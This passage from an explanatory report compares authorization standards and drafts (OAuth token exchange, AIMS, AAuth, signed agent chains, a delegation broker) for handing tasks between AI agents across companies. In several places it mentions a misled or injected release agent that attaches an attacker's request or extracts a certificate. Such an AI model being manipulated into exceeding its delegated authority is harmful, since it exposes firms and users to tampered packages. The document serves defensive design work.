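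Short token lifetimes cause a different problem when an agent has to wait for a person. If each token lasts ten minutes and the terminology agent has to wait until seven in the morning for the developer's answer, every token above it in the chain will have expired and it will have nothing valid to exchange. Jones and colleagues allow a server to issue a refresh token for work that continues without the user. But each agent in the chain would then hold a longer-lived credential, and the ten-minute limit would lose much of its value.

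The translation company also has its own authorization server, and Kasselman and colleagues recommend an extra exchange for this case. The documentation agent trades its token at the firm's server for a signed grant, then presents the grant to the translation company's server and gets a token that works there. The two servers must already trust each other, which is reasonable for a regular supplier but not for an agent that the documentation agent has just found. Reece (2026) submitted a problem statement on this to the IETF, *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, arguing that existing methods suit a single zone of trust and a few handovers, but don't adequately express or verify authority that agents pass on repeatedly across companies.

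Prasad and colleagues, who work at Oracle, JPMorgan Chase, Telefonica and Aryaka, propose a fix that keeps token exchange. A server gives each job an identifier that stays the same throughout, and picks one of six sets of rules. The sets differ in how much of the job's path a service sees (all of it, a selection or only the current agent) and in what evidence supports the record of that path. The simpler sets rely on everyone trusting the servers to keep the record honestly, while in the stronger ones each agent signs its own step and links it to the earlier steps, so a spliced chain fails the check.

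This looks like the right kind of fix, but it is a large one. The draft runs to more than a hundred pages, and in the stronger versions each agent needs a signing key and someone has to store the proofs. It doesn't cover chains that split and rejoin, as they would if the documentation agent used five translators at once. It also doesn't address whether the request itself is safe, so a correctly signed chain could still end in a tampered package.

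### The case for combining

Kasselman and colleagues make the fullest argument for building on existing standards. The IETF's WIMSE group, which works on identities for running programs, has taken over their draft. Revision 03, dated July 2026, was the last version under the original name, and the group's own version, *draft-ietf-wimse-aims*, had replaced it by September. AIMS stands for Agent Identity Management System, the draft's term for the functions that give an agent an identity and decide what it may do.

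They argue that an agent is software, so its designers aren't starting from scratch. IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), the minutes of a June meeting, records Pieter Kasselman complaining of an illusion that everything is new and a tendency to invent "AI" protocols. Brian Campbell, a co-author who also edited the token exchange standard, added that authorization looks simple but has many security edge cases. People working on OAuth have spent more than a decade finding those cases, and a new protocol would probably run into them again. Large firms already run OAuth servers, and replacing infrastructure takes years.

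Several of the pieces would help the firm directly. For example, Kasselman and colleagues don't accept a developer typing "yes" in a message during an A2A task as authorization. The agent has to get the approval through the authorization server, which could, for instance, send a notification to the developer's phone and issue a token only after the developer replies.

Another piece, the transaction token, protects requests inside a company. Suppose the manual's broker consists of several programs, one to store pages, one to update the search index and one to rebuild the website. If they passed the documentation agent's token around, a thief who found it in any of their logs could use it to make other changes. The broker can instead trade it for a transaction token, which is tied to a single change and fails if anyone alters the details. But a transaction token works only inside one zone of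 trust, so it wouldn't work at the translation company.

For cancelling access, the warnings between services that Kasselman and colleagues propose could use the Shared Signals Framework, a standard from the OpenID Foundation. A service that gets such a warning should discard its stored tokens and check again. Set against the terms that A2A leaves undefined, the pieces cover a good deal:

| What A2A leaves open | Existing or drafted piece | What remains unsettled |
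|---|---|---|
| Scope | OAuth scopes | Each service invents its own, so `manual:write` may mean something else elsewhere |
| Form of the permission | A signed token that names the user and the agents | Long chains have no common form |
| Validity | An expiry time in the token | The token doesn't end when the task does |
| Revocation | Shared Signals warnings | Every service has to subscribe and act on them |
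| Onward sharing | Token exchange | Each server applies its own policy |
| Checking the result | A service or broker outside the model | Somebody has to turn the task into rules |

Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that their draft leaves out the last row, how to translate an agent's assignment (its "mission") into permissions. They also acknowledge that phone approval doesn't fit well when an agent needs an answer partway through a job, because the standard for it assumes that the agent's program starts the exchange.

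At the June meeting, Yaron Sheffer supported the work but thought the text felt like a "shopping list of standards", with no clear account of when a firm needs OAuth and when the identity system is enough. Another participant asked the group to cover chains of several agents. That request was fair, because the rules for access tokens in revision 03 name one agent and one user, and longer chains depend on the exchange methods that Prasad and colleagues want to repair.

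Some of the "existing standards" are unfinished. The WIMSE group's IETF slides from July listed seven documents that would supply an agent's identity and proof of possession, all of them drafts. The IETF's managers were reviewing one, and another had reached its last call for comments.

The approach nevertheless has support in industry. Its authors work at companies that include Amazon, Okta and OpenAI. Carleton (2026), who works at Anthropic, adapted the AIMS design in *Workload Authorization Grant* for platforms that host many agents per customer. The platform signs a statement identifying the agent that is asking for access. The service's authorization server, which approves the platform once, then exchanges the statement for a token. Carleton is also involved with MCP, and told the WIMSE group that every conversation with large companies turns to how agents should log in.

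### The case for something new

Dick Hardt, who edited the original OAuth 2.0 standard, said at a meeting of the IETF's OAuth group on 1 June 2026 that OAuth lacks the right foundation for what agents need (IETF, *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03*, 2026). He did not object to others extending OAuth where a deployment needs only a little more from it.

Hardt's alternative, AAuth, gives an agent a mission that connects the many requests it makes in pursuit of one goal. Under OAuth, the developer approves a list of permissions, such as `manual:write`. A mission might be "release version 4.2 and update everything that depends on it", and the agent could contact services that nobody thought of when the release began. A mission suits an agent better than a list of permissions does because the agent chooses its steps as it goes.

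It is less clear what a mission can enforce. Ted Hardie warned at the Vienna session that a token identifying a request as part of a mission is different from a token that authorizes an action, and he wanted the two kept apart. A misled release agent would attach the same mission to the attacker's request as to its own, so someone or something still has to decide whether adding a file to the package belongs to releasing version 4.2. Kasselman and colleagues leave that decision outside their draft. AAuth's mission gives a service more context for the decision but does not settle it.

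By Hardt's count, AAuth had three deployments in June and four more on the way. Most of its rivals had fewer known deployments, but the OAuth group hadn't decided whether to adopt AAuth, and Hardt wasn't sure it had enough traction yet.

The Agent Identity Protocol is harder to assess because several authors are using the name, or its initials, AIP, for different drafts. It can't gather much support while the name means several things, and a firm that wanted to adopt AIP would first have to find out which draft was meant. George Fletcher, who had collected the recent proposals with help from Claude, told the OAuth group that authors had submitted 32 drafts about agents and delegation in six months. Seven dealt with the mechanics of delegation alone. Fletcher asked whether the drafts on agent identity, AIP included, could be folded into the WIMSE identities.

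OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) is a proposal to extend OpenID Connect with a record of the delegation chain. The account of chain splicing lists OIDC-A 1.0 among the affected specifications, so it has the same problem as token exchange. A new format will keep this weakness if it also leaves the record unsigned.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, supports narrower additions. In June 2026, it announced that its authorization group had approved two working drafts (OpenID Foundation, 2026). One covers what should happen when a service can't yet allow an action because something else, such as an approval, has to come first, as with a paused A2A task. The other covers permission to use MCP tools.

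The smallest new piece would be an authorization object for A2A, tied to one task. No version of A2A defines one, so the following is invented:

```json
{
  "task": "task-manual-42",
  "on_behalf_of": "developer",
  "agent": "spiffe://firm.example/docs-agent",
  "allowed": ["edit /manual/install", "edit /manual/upgrade"],
  "ends": "task end, or 06:00 UTC at the latest",
  "may_pass_on": false,
  "cancel_at": "https://login.firm.example/cancel"
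}
```

An object like this would settle most of the questions that A2A leaves to each pair of companies, and it could reuse the identifier that A2A already gives each task. The list of allowed edits would be hard to define because every service describes its actions differently. Linking the object to the end of the task would also be hard, because the broker would need a signal from A2A that the task was over, or else have to rely on the time limit. Both problems could be solved for a manual, but a standard has to solve them for payments and medical records as well.

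| Proposal | What it would add | Status and backing |
|---|---|---|
| AAuth | A mission that connects many requests | Hardt's protocol, with three deployments in June 2026 and no decision by the OAuth group |
| Agent Identity Protocol | An identity for each agent | Several drafts under one name |
| OpenID Connect for Agents | A delegation record built on OpenID Connect | A proposal numbered 1.0, open to chain splicing |
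| Signed agent chains | Proof of each step in a token exchange | June 2026 draft by Prasad and colleagues, from four companies |
| Authorization object for A2A | Limits that belong to one task | Not part of A2A |

NIST, the US standards agency, hasn't chosen between combining existing standards and writing new ones. As of late April 2026, according to Otsuka and colleagues, its cybersecurity center had published a concept paper that lists five areas to work on but gives no guidance on how to build anything. In February, NIST's AI center had started an initiative on standards for AI agents.

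In a show of hands at the Vienna session, 154 people favored forming an IETF group on agent communication and 51 opposed it, but only 38 thought its proposed scope was correct, against 124 who didn't. While 137 people said they would write or review drafts, only 42 said they would implement the protocols. Part of that gap is to be expected, since some of those present don't write software for a living, but it still suggests that there will be more drafts than working programs for a while.

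Stephen Farrell told the session that the authorization information to be passed around is very complicated, and that nobody has a proof of concept showing that programs can handle it safely. Farrell suggested waiting for one. Suresh Krishnan, one of the group's proposers, expected OAuth's specialists to decide what an agent is allowed to do, so even a new agent protocol from the IETF would probably leave the documentation agent's permissions to OAuth.

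### Eight requirements and nine standards

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) rates nine standards and token formats on eight requirements. The requirements come from a test that assumes an attacker controls everything the model writes. To pass, the agent must still be unable to exceed the authority delegated to it or use a stolen credential from another machine, and the system must leave a trail that shows who did what.

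Two of the nine, macaroons and Biscuit, are token formats in which any holder can add restrictions but nobody can remove them. With either format, the release agent could restrict its own token to the manual before passing it on, without contacting a server.

| Requirement | Fully met by | Partly met by |
|---|---|---|
| Every step traces back to a person's grant | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, SPIFFE, MCP |
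| Each delegation only narrows authority | Macaroons, Biscuit | OAuth 2.1, token exchange |
| A stolen token is useless elsewhere | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP | Macaroons, Biscuit, MCP |
| Credentials last only a short time | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Keys change automatically | SPIFFE | None |
| Revocation reaches every checkpoint quickly | None | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, SPIFFE, macaroons, Biscuit |
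| A complete log that nobody can quietly alter | None | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, Biscuit, MCP |
| Something outside the model makes the decision | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit | MCP |

No standard fully meets more than three of the eight requirements. Dantuluri and Sundi conclude that the pieces exist but that nobody has written a standard way to use them together at each handover. The table supports this for six requirements, but even all nine standards together fall short on revocation and logging. Kasselman and colleagues would reply that the list omits Shared Signals, which is meant for revocation, and that their draft specifies what a log must record.

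The authors based the ratings on their own reading of the specifications and invite others to check them. Some ratings need checking, because two of the tables disagree about MCP. One credits it with partial key rotation and partial revocation but no logging, while the other credits it with logging but not key rotation or revocation.

Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker of about 160 lines of Python that combines the pieces. At each handover, it issues a new short-lived token that covers only the sub-task and works only with the receiving agent's identity. The broker itself also checks every tool call. They compared it with a setup they consider common, in which all the agents share one bearer token. In an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions, they ran 2,000 random delegations and assumed each time that an attacker had taken over the last agent. The attacker could reach all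 8,100 actions with the shared token and an average of 1.5 with the broker.

These numbers follow from the trial's design. The shared token opened everything, so a compromised agent was bound to reach everything, and 1.5 is the average size of the sub-tasks that the researchers handed out. The trial shows that their program works as intended, but not how much a real firm would gain, because a real firm has to work out what each sub-task needs. The comparison with an existing agent framework didn't use a language model either. The researchers used a scripted agent because they were testing the permissions, not the model's judgment.

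The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. One other attack succeeded, as the researchers expected, because the broker accepts requests from an attacker who can present both the victim's identity and token. The protection therefore depends on the SPIFFE checks described earlier, and an injected command that gets the release agent's own certificate from the helper would defeat it.

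Two other limits matter for the dispute over standards. The broker uses the same secret key to sign and check its tokens. The translation company would have to ask the firm's broker to check every request or hold the key itself, which would also let it create tokens. The trial tested a single company's system, so it provides little evidence about the cross-company case, where the existing standards are weakest. The broker also can't stop the tampered release, because publishing is part of the release agent's task.

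Both authors work at VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles, and they haven't released the test program. Their broker adds about 2.6 millionths of a second to each decision. Even a slower version would be practical, so speed is unlikely to decide whether to combine existing standards or write new ones.

### A second reading of the same gap

Otsuka and colleagues reviewed ten standards, drafts and guidelines in April and also found that none covers the whole job. They rated only SPIFFE and the WIMSE work ready for use, and only for identity. In their view, OAuth handles one handover well but cannot chain several or connect a scope to an agent's skills. They marked the AIMS draft as partial because its security sections were unfinished. By July those sections had text, though most of it refers readers to the security advice in the standards that the draft combines.

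The two analyses agree on the weak point but draw opposite lessons from it. Dantuluri and Sundi think someone has to combine mature parts. Otsuka and colleagues name five gaps and write that "more engineering effort alone will not close them". The gaps are in checking what an agent intends, holding someone responsible along a chain of delegations, protecting the integrity of an agent's identity, fixing weak and opaque governance, and keeping all of this running at an acceptable cost.

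Responsibility along a chain looks like the most ordinary engineering problem of the five. Signing each step would solve much of it, and Prasad and colleagues describe how. Intent is harder because no token can prove that a request serves the developer's purpose. New protocols have this limit as much as old ones. AAuth could state the mission more fully than OAuth does, but a service would still have to judge whether a request fits it. Otsuka and colleagues' argument is therefore a reason to do research, and it doesn't favor any of the new drafts.

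They also object to asking a person for approval by phone, because people can't answer as fast as agents ask. Kasselman and colleagues recommend this method. It would suit a weekly release but not a coding assistant's constant requests.

### What would decide it

The dispute is narrower than one might expect from the number of drafts. Kasselman and colleagues, Dantuluri and Sundi, and Otsuka and colleagues all want each agent to have its own verifiable identity and only the authority its task needs. None thinks a single existing standard is enough, and all treat the way one agent passes authority to the next as unfinished work.

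People disagree about whether a firm should express an agent's purpose in the protocol or work it out beforehand and ask for ordinary permissions. They also disagree about timing. Kasselman told the OAuth group that some work should let people move ahead now with the OAuth systems they have, while deeper changes could take nearly a decade and might show that the infrastructure needs an overhaul. Hardt wants to start the overhaul now. A firm could act on both views by using token exchange this year without assuming it will last.

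Experiments could settle a good part of this, and the useful ones would involve companies that haven't built their systems together. Two firms would each run their own authorization server, with agents on different software, and hand a task through at least three agents. Neither would get special help from the other beyond what the standards contain. They could then check whether:

- the last service can tell who asked for the work and which agents handled it;
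- any agent managed to end up with more authority than the developer allowed;
- a spliced record gets through;
- cancelling the developer's approval stops the last agent, and after how many minutes;
- a task that waits overnight can resume without a long-lived credential;
- the firms had to agree on anything privately before it worked.

The most informative result would be whether companies need private agreements to make the combined standards work. If configuration alone is enough, there is little reason to replace the standards. If every pair of companies has to agree privately on what scopes mean and what form the chain takes, the combination doesn't yet work as a standard, and someone has to write the missing part, either as an addition to token exchange or as a new protocol. AAuth would have to pass the same test, with deployments that don't depend on its inventor.
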